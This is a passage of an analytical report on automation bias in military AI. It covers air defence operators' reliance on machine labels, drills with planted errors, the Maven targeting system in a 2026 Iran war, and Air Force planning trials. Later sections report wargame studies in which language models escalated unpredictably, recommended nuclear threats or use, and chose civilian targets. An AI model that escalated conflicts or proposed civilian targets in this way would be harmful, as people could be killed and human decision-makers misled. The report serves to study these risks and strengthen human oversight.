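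Having operators make their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation can also go wrong. Among 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, some stuck to their first answer when the AI disagreed, and when the AI agreed, it could make them too trusting later. Hiding the recommendation altogether isn't clearly better. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles seemed to examine the data more closely without a recommendation, but extra data improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

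A middle course is to show the advice only when it conflicts with the operator's own answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this on a civilian task, deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. People kept a correct answer 84 per cent of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and switched from a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time when right advice contradicted it. They resisted bad advice better than with ordinary advice, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different.

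For an air defence crew, the main obstacle is time. A designer could show the speed, height and route of an unknown track for three seconds before revealing the computer's label. That delay hardly matters for a returning jet, but it would use 9 of the operator's 35 seconds if three missiles were handled in turn. In a West Point experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people also classified aircraft before receiving advice, in scenarios lasting only 7 or 10 seconds, so this order is at least possible at that speed. Showing the data first makes most sense for slow or ambiguous tracks and least for objects on a steep ballistic path.

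Time pressure may further weaken operators' independent judgment. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, accuracy fell by 44 per cent when the system made an error under high time pressure, and by 31 per cent when it did so under low pressure. The difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level of pressure. Most participants failed to overturn the system's errors even when they had the most time.

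Most of this evidence comes from civilian work. Of the 35 studies in the review, 11 concerned health care and five concerned national security. One aircraft-identification study supplied 9,000 of the participants. Experiments with soldiers tend to be much smaller. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that obscured their vision to different degrees and fired rifles fitted with an identification system that was 100 or 60 per cent reliable. Both the goggles and the system's reliability had significant effects, but a test of twelve soldiers choosing targets on a range cannot show how a Patriot crew would read a screen. The civilian results are good enough for choosing which designs to test on crews, but not for predicting how many friendly aircraft a design would save.

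### Alarms

An ordinary alarm turns uncertain evidence into a yes or no. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which an alarm with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than one with only "ok" and "too high". An air defence alarm could distinguish "possible missile, check speed" from "missile, confirmed by two sensors". Checking a middle-level alarm takes a few seconds, and crews will start ignoring these alarms if they sound for every returning jet.

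The absence of an alarm can also mislead operators. Across five visual-search experiments in Romeo and Conti's review, people found it harder to notice a target that the AI had missed than to recognise a false alarm. In another reviewed experiment, 40 people monitored a warning system that was 70 per cent reliable, and those in the high-risk condition trusted it more. A crew under attack may therefore need regular prompts to check tracks that have not triggered an alarm, especially if a sensor is down.

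Making alerts more prominent is not always enough. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several warnings to keep hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and other controls, and four months later regulators opened an investigation that included the new software. Drivers differ from trained crews, but anyone can learn to dismiss a message that requires no thought. If IFF fails, the display could instead make the operator select the other evidence that the track is hostile before it accepts an order to fire. This step might take three seconds, and the commander would have to decide in advance whether to waive it during a mass missile attack.

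## Training operators and measuring how far they rely on the machine

Even a good display helps little if operators approve whatever it shows. Hawley found that the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to do this. Better training might have taught them to check. A force can tell whether its training works only if it measures how often operators follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

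### Knowing a little about AI

The largest experiment on this problem, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave a simple aircraft-recognition task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

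People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices tend to be wary of AI, people who know a little are overconfident in it, and people who know a lot are more balanced.

Changing an answer can be the right decision, though, because the advice may be correct. Better evidence on the quality of these decisions comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. In this group, only about half of the changes made by people with little AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This gives some support to teaching operators about AI, although people who know a lot about it may differ in other ways too. It also suggests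 that a one-day introductory course could do harm by making wary people overconfident.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It counts errors only in the easier rounds, in which people could check each aircraft against a guide.

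Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. The two groups did not use correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The study therefore concludes that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice.

Cadets also paid attention to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. (The study's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as its text does, so the comparison is more dependable than the exact figures.)

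The cadets trusted the system more when it was described as well tested, even though right and wrong advice were equally likely under both descriptions. The study treats this as a sign of good calibration. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description gave the cadets no information about the accuracy of the advice. A manufacturer's brochure might raise trust in the same way. Crews need the system's measured error rates for the situations they will face, such as jets returning without a working transponder.

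### Why the adjusted error rates are higher

The study estimates that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and opinions about it. These figures are about twice the raw ones, mainly because they leave out trials in which the advice was right.

The raw rates are 20 errors in 516 trials for cadets and 143 in 1,592 for civilians. Those totals appear to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. If half of the advice was wrong, as the random assignment implies, cadets made 20 errors in about 258 trials with wrong advice, or 7.8 per cent, and civilians made 143 in about 796, or 18.0 per cent. The adjustment itself therefore changed very little. The higher rates are more useful to a designer because they estimate how often a person fails to stop the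 machine when it is wrong.

The same check casts doubt on the finding about unused advice. Cadets would have had about 258 trials with correct advice, and the study counts 229 of them as algorithm aversion. That count probably includes trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, because otherwise it would mean they ignored correct advice 89 per cent of the time.

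A rough reconstruction suggests that cadets may also have been better than civilians at taking good advice. During practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the trials where the advice was correct, and accepted the correction in 29, or about half. Civilians would have accepted about 78 of 382 corrections, or a fifth. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed accuracy of the first answers.

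### Whether training made the difference

*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that West Point's military and AI education may explain the gap, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. One difficulty is that the researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. Recognising an aircraft does not require knowledge of technology, as the researchers point out, but willingness to take an algorithm's advice may well have changed in that time.

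The groups also differed before any training. West Point selects its students, and 59 per cent of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent of the civilians. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

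Skill may also explain part of the gap. A person who is right 52 per cent of the time when choosing between two answers is almost guessing and has good reason to listen to an adviser, whereas the cadets had less need of one. The study adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

If AI education were responsible, people within each group who knew more about AI should also have made fewer errors, but in the adjusted model, AI background had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence against the training explanation, since the cadets made just 20 errors in all. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to take the training a year earlier than others and compare the two groups before the later group starts.

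The experiment also measured only some kinds of reliance. The AI always offered an answer when it was the adviser, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice an aircraft it had missed. Keeping a first answer also does not necessarily show distrust. A cadet who has clearly seen the shape of a tail may be confident in that observation and have no particular opinion of the AI.

### Serving officers and allied forces

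Officers with decades of service may treat AI differently from cadets. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws many future generals and admirals. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems that varied in purpose, precision, human control, expected casualties and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise.

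One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from a strike system that left no person accountable. In the earlier example of 95 friendly and 5 hostile tracks, software that labelled 95 per cent of each group correctly would still be wrong in half of its "hostile" labels. Senior officers who set accuracy requirements need to practise this calculation as much as operators do.

The survey had nearly 100 usable responses, and Lushenko noted in *Trust but verify* (2024) that it did not represent the whole US military. A second survey of nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities found that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. West Point cadets were more cautious and tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans. The surveys asked different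 questions, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that all young officers will behave like the West Point sample.

Officers' stated trust in AI may not predict how they act. According to the title of an article by Lushenko (2023), American officers may support using military AI even when they distrust it. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for watching a crew accept and reject labels.

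*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments from Israel with 2,015 military personnel and a close replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

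The result shows a preference for a human source. Trainers would also need to know how often crews approved bad targets and refused good ones. The researchers believe the extra detail encouraged more thoughtful decisions, but in the earlier experiment with students, detail hardly helped people catch errors.

Even operators who correctly judge an algorithm's reliability can approve bad targets if they are ordered to follow its recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that standard procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Retraining operators would not correct this, because the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the procedures.

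In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on visible objects. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people felt confident in their own perception. This finding may not apply to air defence, because radar operators cannot see the aircraft and so have less evidence to check a label against.

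These experiments used different tasks, so they cannot show that one ally's forces trust machines more than another's. To make that comparison, allies who plan to share a system would need to give their crews the same test. The Defense Post's *UK, US Test When Medics Trust AI With Life-or-Death Decisions* describes a precedent, in which joint British and American trials examined when soldiers would let AI make decisions about treating casualties.

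### Drills with planted errors

With few changes, Horowitz and Kahn's task could become a drill. An operator first identifies a simulated track from its speed, height and route, then sees the computer's label and gives a final answer. The instructors know which labels are wrong. Real displays usually show the label from the start, so some drills should too.

The planted cases have to test for both kinds of mistake. If every surprising label is wrong, a crew can get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual.

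| Planted case | Example | Correct response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend labelled hostile | Returning jet marked as a missile | Check speed and hold fire | Over-reliance |
| Attacker labelled friendly | Hostile drone marked as an ally's | Challenge the label | Over-reliance |
| Attacker missing from the main display | Cruise missile filtered out as clutter | Find it in the list of hidden tracks | Over-reliance, by omission |
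| Correct label that looks doubtful | Real missile after three false alarms | Check it quickly and accept the label | Under-reliance |

The missing attacker tests for the errors of omission that the West Point experiment could not measure. War on the Rocks (2026) calls a related problem the "triage trap", in which AI removes options before a commander has seen them. The drill must therefore test whether crews look for tracks that the main display does not show.

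Planted errors may also make crews more alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. But if one label in five is wrong in every drill and only one in fifty is wrong in operations, crews may become too suspicious. Instructors can run some sessions with many errors, to collect enough data for a score, and others with a realistic number or none. They should tell crews that the rate will vary.

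The experiments with cadets, officers and civilians did not test whether such drills reduce friendly fire. A force could start by giving the drills to randomly chosen crews and comparing their results with those of crews who train as usual.

### Separate scores for over-reliance and under-reliance

Each crew needs two scores:

over-reliance = wrong labels accepted ÷ all wrong labels

under-reliance = correct labels rejected ÷ all correct labels

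Suppose three crews each see 200 labelled tracks, of which 40 have the wrong label.

| Crew | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 160 (0%) | 80% |
| B | 10 of 40 (25%) | 30 of 160 (19%) | 80% |
| C | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 88% |

Crews A and B had the same overall result, but crew A got it by approving every label. Crew B stopped three-quarters of the computer's errors but also rejected 30 correct labels. Which crew is safer depends on how many of those 30 tracks were real attackers, so instructors should also record what each track was.

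If operators answer before seeing the label, instructors can calculate narrower scores. They measure over-reliance only in cases where the operator was right and the label was wrong, and under-reliance only in cases where the operator was wrong and the label was right. Both scores exclude cases where the operator already agreed with the label. Such cases probably inflated the West Point figure for algorithm aversion.

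Small drills can give false reassurance. A crew that catches all of 10 planted errors could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the crew catches all of 60 errors, the upper limit falls to about 5 per cent. Few crews will see 60 wrong labels in an afternoon, so instructors should add up results over several months, with separate totals for slow aircraft and ballistic missiles.

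Testing the crew and the computer separately is also worthwhile. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. If adding the crew makes the computer less accurate on ballistic missiles, that supports more automatic fire against those missiles. If adding the computer makes the crew less accurate on returning jets, the display could show the computer's label later.

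### Practice without the machine

Operators cannot judge a machine's label well unless they have some skill at identifying tracks themselves. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none correctly. Skilled people have less reason to take advice, but confidence can also lead them to dismiss good advice. Practice without the machine should therefore include prompt feedback, so that operators learn which tracks they tend to get wrong.

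Some sessions should disable or degrade only part of the system. Instructors might switch off IFF halfway through an attack, or let it show old replies as *Gettysburg*'s equipment did, and see whether the crew notices and tells the next watch. A crew whose unaided score falls from one quarter to the next needs more of this practice, even if it still scores well with the computer.

### Retraining after a software change

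A software update can make trained habits wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 "hostile" labels on slow tracks used to be wrong, and crews learned to reject about 20. An update then cuts the number of wrong labels to 5. A crew that still rejects 20 of every 100 will now dismiss at least 15 real attackers. If an update instead makes the labels less accurate, crews will go on accepting labels that they should now check.

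Before crews use a new version of the system in operations, they should learn which errors have become more or less common and repeat the drills with it. Crews who fail could keep the authority to fire in self-defence but need another unit's approval to fire for any other reason. New IFF codes, a revised library of enemy missiles or a move to busier airspace can also change the error rates, so crews should take at least a short retest after any of these changes.

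Allies seldom update their equipment on the same day. For a few weeks, one country's battery may label a returning jet as friendly while a neighbouring country's battery, still on the older version, labels the same jet as a missile. Both crews should have practised handling that disagreement and know whom to call.

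## Checking AI-written plans and target recommendations

A radar operator checks one label at a time, but a headquarters that uses AI may receive hundreds of proposed targets in a day and thousands of draft plans in an hour. Its staff usually have longer than a battery crew to check each item, but they also have to look for mistakes other than misidentification. A plan can identify every object correctly and still send an aircraft through an ally's firing zone, or include an attack that an ally's government has not approved.

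### From sensor data to a strike order

The US military does much of this work on the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps. Maven combines many data feeds on one map, and the version US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. When a user selects a target, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system.

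Large language models can answer plain-language questions about all this data, find patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action. Commanders can also ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

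A person can therefore reject a label, change the proposed weapon or route, or refuse to order the strike. But each decision depends on the ones before it. An officer comparing two aircraft for a strike is unlikely to ask again whether the analyst identified the building correctly.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without making the analysis less rigorous, but its evidence covers speed and staff numbers, not how often the targets were wrong. A cell of 20 also has fewer people who might know that an allied patrol moved into a village that morning.

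### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) gives a similar pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. A Pentagon official told a conference that Maven's users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO has its own version of Maven.

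Officials have said much less about how well the checking worked. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign that the United States calls Operation Epic Fury, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during Operation Epic Fury*. He did not name any AI system. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance for Al-Monitor's April article. Outsiders cannot tell whether the human decisions improved on the software's recommendations without knowing how many recommendations staff rejected and how many of those were wrong.

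Staff may have had little time to check each target. If 20 people had each spent a full 12-hour shift on the first day's 1,000 targets, they would have averaged about 14 minutes per target. Central Command probably had far more people, and staff had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, though information prepared in advance can go out of date.

This appears to have happened in the city of Minab, where an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school on the first day and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. Accounts of AI's role differ. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that intelligence maps did not show the school, and mentions an inadequately supervised AI-generated target list. But Klare cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause,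 and considers AI's role unclear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people.

Semafor notes that satellite images of the Minab school showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt the target. More time with the same record would not have helped them much. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, staff could proceed without responding to the alerts. The same weakness could kill allied soldiers who had moved into a captured barracks that the database still listed as hostile.

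Fresh data can also mislead. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader in Syria. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but this did not establish who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

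### What the Air Force's planning trials measured

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 2, held that summer, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that chose the best weapon for a target someone had already identified. The official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem.

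According to the official account, the software was also about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. If a tool produced 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid at 70 per cent accuracy, and 600 would still be invalid at 90 per cent.

Some of these mistakes are easy to miss. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the trials, said the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. The weapon and the target in such a plan both exist, so a reviewer has to notice that the plan ignores the weather.

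DASH 3 followed in the autumn, with American, Canadian and British participants. Both the participants and the AI tools had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft from a damaged base and protect a drifting navy ship, among other tasks. The tools could produce a plan in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard, Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

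Neither the official account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* explains who judged the plans, by what criteria, or whether the judges knew which came from software. The tools had to account for fuel, timing, risk, routes and the mix of forces, so "viable" probably means the available forces could have carried out the plan. A viable plan was not necessarily the best one, or one that every ally would have agreed to.

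The comparison also favoured the software in several ways. The Air Force compared the best tool with the people as a group and did not publish the other tools' scores. That tool's maker had cleaned and reformatted the briefing data beforehand. The people worked under deliberately imposed stress on problems outside their normal training, with unclassified substitutes for the data they knew. One had only two years' training. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, pointed out many of these limits to Breaking Defense. He added that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

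Ohlund said the team "didn't observe hallucinations during the experiment". That is encouraging, but the software worked from about 20 pages of checked documents, which makes hallucinations less likely. A real headquarters receives late, incomplete and contradictory reports. Organisers also added the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the trial was a weak test of the kind of omission Claude had described.

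At a 3 per cent failure rate, a headquarters that carried out 20 plans a day without checking them would have about a 46 per cent chance of at least one unworkable plan each day. Official accounts report that participants came to trust the tools more. One American lieutenant, at first a sceptic, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But the accounts do not report whether participants could pick out the bad plans, and they give no scores for over-reliance or under-reliance, so they do not show whether that trust matched the tools' reliability.

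The British and Canadian participants showed that allies can work with the same tools on unclassified data. But the published accounts do not describe any problem in which the three countries had different rules, or in which a plan would have endangered an ally whose recorded position was out of date. A later round, described in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), tested how the Air Force and Space Force manage battles together.

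### Fifty hours to review one hour's work

One person would need 50 hours to review all 6,000 solutions from DASH 2 at 30 seconds each. Keeping up with one tool would take fifty reviewers working without a break. In 30 seconds, a reviewer might notice the wrong type of aircraft but wouldn't have time to phone an ally.

Nobody needs 300 solutions to one problem. If the software ranked them and people reviewed only the top three for each of the 20 problems, they would have 60 plans to read. At ten minutes each, that would take one person ten hours, or ten people an hour. The ranking would then be the most important part of the software, because staff would never see the lower-ranked options. A tool that ranks by speed may place a slower route that avoids an ally's battery too low for anyone to review it. Reviewers should be able to change the ranking criteria and should check a few low-ranked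 plans each day.

### Whether language models recommend escalation

A plan that passes every check on fuel and routes can still start a wider war. Researchers began testing language models for this risk by having them play governments in wargames. In the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, five models each played eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers.

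Users can change this behaviour considerably. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful version of that wargame with a small, freely available model. The average escalation score fell by 48 per cent when they cut the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 1 to almost zero. Telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

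Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they tested one model with ten runs per setting and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A model told always to look for de-escalation could badly serve a staff under real attack, because withholding force on a wrong belief is also a miscalculation.

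Deadlines seem to make some models escalate further. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, lost every game without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. On the escalation scale, where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks all-out nuclear war, its median peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a staff officer who types "we need an answer by 0600" may change what the model recommends.

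The largest of these experiments is closer to how a staff officer might ask a model for advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many variations of 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, asking every question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of responses, but they chose threats much more often, in as many as 22 per cent of responses for one model.

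The models' recommendations also varied by country. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. France's rate was close to Russia's. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may be strategically appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. But in a coalition, American and French staffs could describe the same crisis to the same model and receive different advice. The experiment's options also did not include consulting allies, which coalition members would often want to do.

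Language can matter as much as nationality. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. The rest of the prompt was in English both times. In the same situation in the main experiment, French cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40 per cent to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 per cent to 100. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The scenario was a board game in which launching always won, so the rates are weak evidence of how models would behave in a real crisis, but they are a good reason not to test a shared tool only in English.

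Models also differ in how they choose targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts in which three models acted as governments. All three attacked some civilian objects, but Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.5 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9. Replacing the model in a planning tool can therefore change the targets the tool proposes, even if its interface looks the same.

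None of these experiments tested Maven or any other model as a military has configured it, and several had the models act as leaders, whereas a staff tool would advise one. The experiments also had no correct answer to compare with, and Jensen and colleagues had no human responses either. They therefore cannot show that AI advice is more dangerous than a human planner's. They do show that one answer from one prompt is poor evidence of what a model tends to recommend. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but repeatable advice can still be bad. In the nuclear experiment, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

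People in charge of automated forces can escalate by accident too. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. This would be risky in a coalition, because an adversary who sees one ally switch to automatic fire may think all the allies have agreed to it. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory wargame, so it does not measure how likely such escalation is.

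### Ways to review a plan

One safeguard is to have a few people draft their own plan before they see the software's, then compare the two. If the staff send the strike aircraft around a valley and the software sends them through it, somebody has to find out why. The human plan should not count as the right answer, since only 48 per cent of human plans passed in DASH 3. A second AI plan is a weaker check when both tools use the same data, because an allied unit missing from the data will be missing from both plans. A human plan takes 19 minutes or more, so a headquarters can draft one only for its most consequential decisions and for a random selection of the rest.

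Sampling can show how reliable a tool is, but not whether a particular plan is sound. As in the crew drills, if reviewers check 60 random cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, or some 300 of the 6,000 solutions. If they check 300 and find none, it could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 60 solutions. Reviewers should also sample more heavily from plans that bring weapons close to allied forces, where an error would do the most harm.

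Any plan that a commander might approve needs a fixed set of checks, however good the tool's record is. The checks below are illustrative.

| Check | What the reviewer compares | What stops the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly positions | Routes and targets with each ally's latest report | A report is too old, or an ally has not answered |
| Target | Recent images with the record the software used | The images differ, or nobody has checked the record recently |
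| Permission | Each task with the national caveats on the forces assigned | A task has no approval from the country concerned |
| Escalation | The action with what the adversary and allies would probably infer from it | It crosses a border or threshold that the commander has not approved |
| Missing factors | The plan with a list that includes weather, fuel and civilian traffic | The software had no data on one of them |

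Software can do some of the checking, such as measuring the distance from every target to every reported friendly unit. It should block the plan when a check fails, not just display a message. A message was not enough at Minab, if CNN's sources are right. An officer who needs to override the block in an emergency should have to enter a name and a reason.

For the escalation check, staff can ask the model the same question several times, reordering the options, removing the deadline, and posing it from an ally's point of view and in an ally's language. If the recommendation changes, they should set the model's advice aside and decide for themselves. They still have to judge a recommendation that stays the same. Someone should also add any options the model left out, starting with calling the ally or delaying.

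One named person should then approve the plan. That person needs enough time to read it and the authority to send it back, and should not be an officer whose performance is judged by the number of targets struck. The record should include what the approver changed or rejected, since many approvals in a row without changes may mean that nobody is really reviewing the plans.

Mistakes in advice about whether to use force can be hard to prove later. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) point out in *Integrators at War* that if a government strikes first because software interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can find out what the troops would have done otherwise. The approver should therefore write down beforehand which facts the plan depends on, such as fuel trucks having reached the border, so that investigators can check them later.

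Müller and colleagues also draw attention to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. After a failure, people tend to blame the developers for the design or the users for an error. But an integrator may have decided which database feeds the target list and whether users can dismiss an alert. Each headquarters should know who made those choices and who can change them.

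### Software that recommends but does not fire

Directive 3000.09 appears to exclude software that only recommends targets. One argument for this exclusion is that a person still decides and remains bound by the laws of war, whatever tool they use. Another is that applying a weapons policy to every program that sorts intelligence could delay useful tools, including those that warn of friendly forces near a target.

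The defence depends on the person making a real decision, not just clicking to approve. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that automation bias could turn approval into "a mere formality". In that case, a targeting tool and a separate missile together do much the same as an autonomous weapon, but the directive's testing and review requirements may apply to neither. Drinkall similarly criticises the public debate for concentrating on weapons that fire by themselves while governments bring language models into command decisions.

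Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions may offer another legal route. It requires member states to review the legality of new weapons and new "means or method of warfare". Müller and colleagues say this arguably covers AI systems that advise on going to war, and their reasoning seems to extend to target recommendations. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but many of its allies have. An ally that reviews an American tool would need to know how the tool performs before the ally's officers act on its recommendations.

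A coalition could agree to test a recommendation tool as strictly as a weapon whenever human approval makes little difference to what gets attacked. It would not have to wait for the United States to change its definition of a weapon. To measure how much difference approval makes, a headquarters could run drills with planted errors, like those for air defence crews, and include a few allied positions among the wrong targets.

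## Sharing data and a common picture among allies

A reviewer who checks a planned route against an ally's latest position report can catch a dangerous plan only if the ally sent the report and the reviewer's system can read it. A battery crew deciding whether to fire on a silent aircraft depends on allies' data in the same way. In several past losses, someone in the coalition had useful information that never reached the people about to fire. In 2003, for example, a Patriot battery in Jordan knew about false missile tracks before the invasion, but the units in Kuwait did not.

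### What allies need to exchange

| Information | What can go wrong without it | What the message should include |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and flight plans | A battery takes a late or diverted jet for an intruder | Time of the last report, planned route, any change |
| IFF codes | A working transponder appears silent | Valid codes and the exact time they change |
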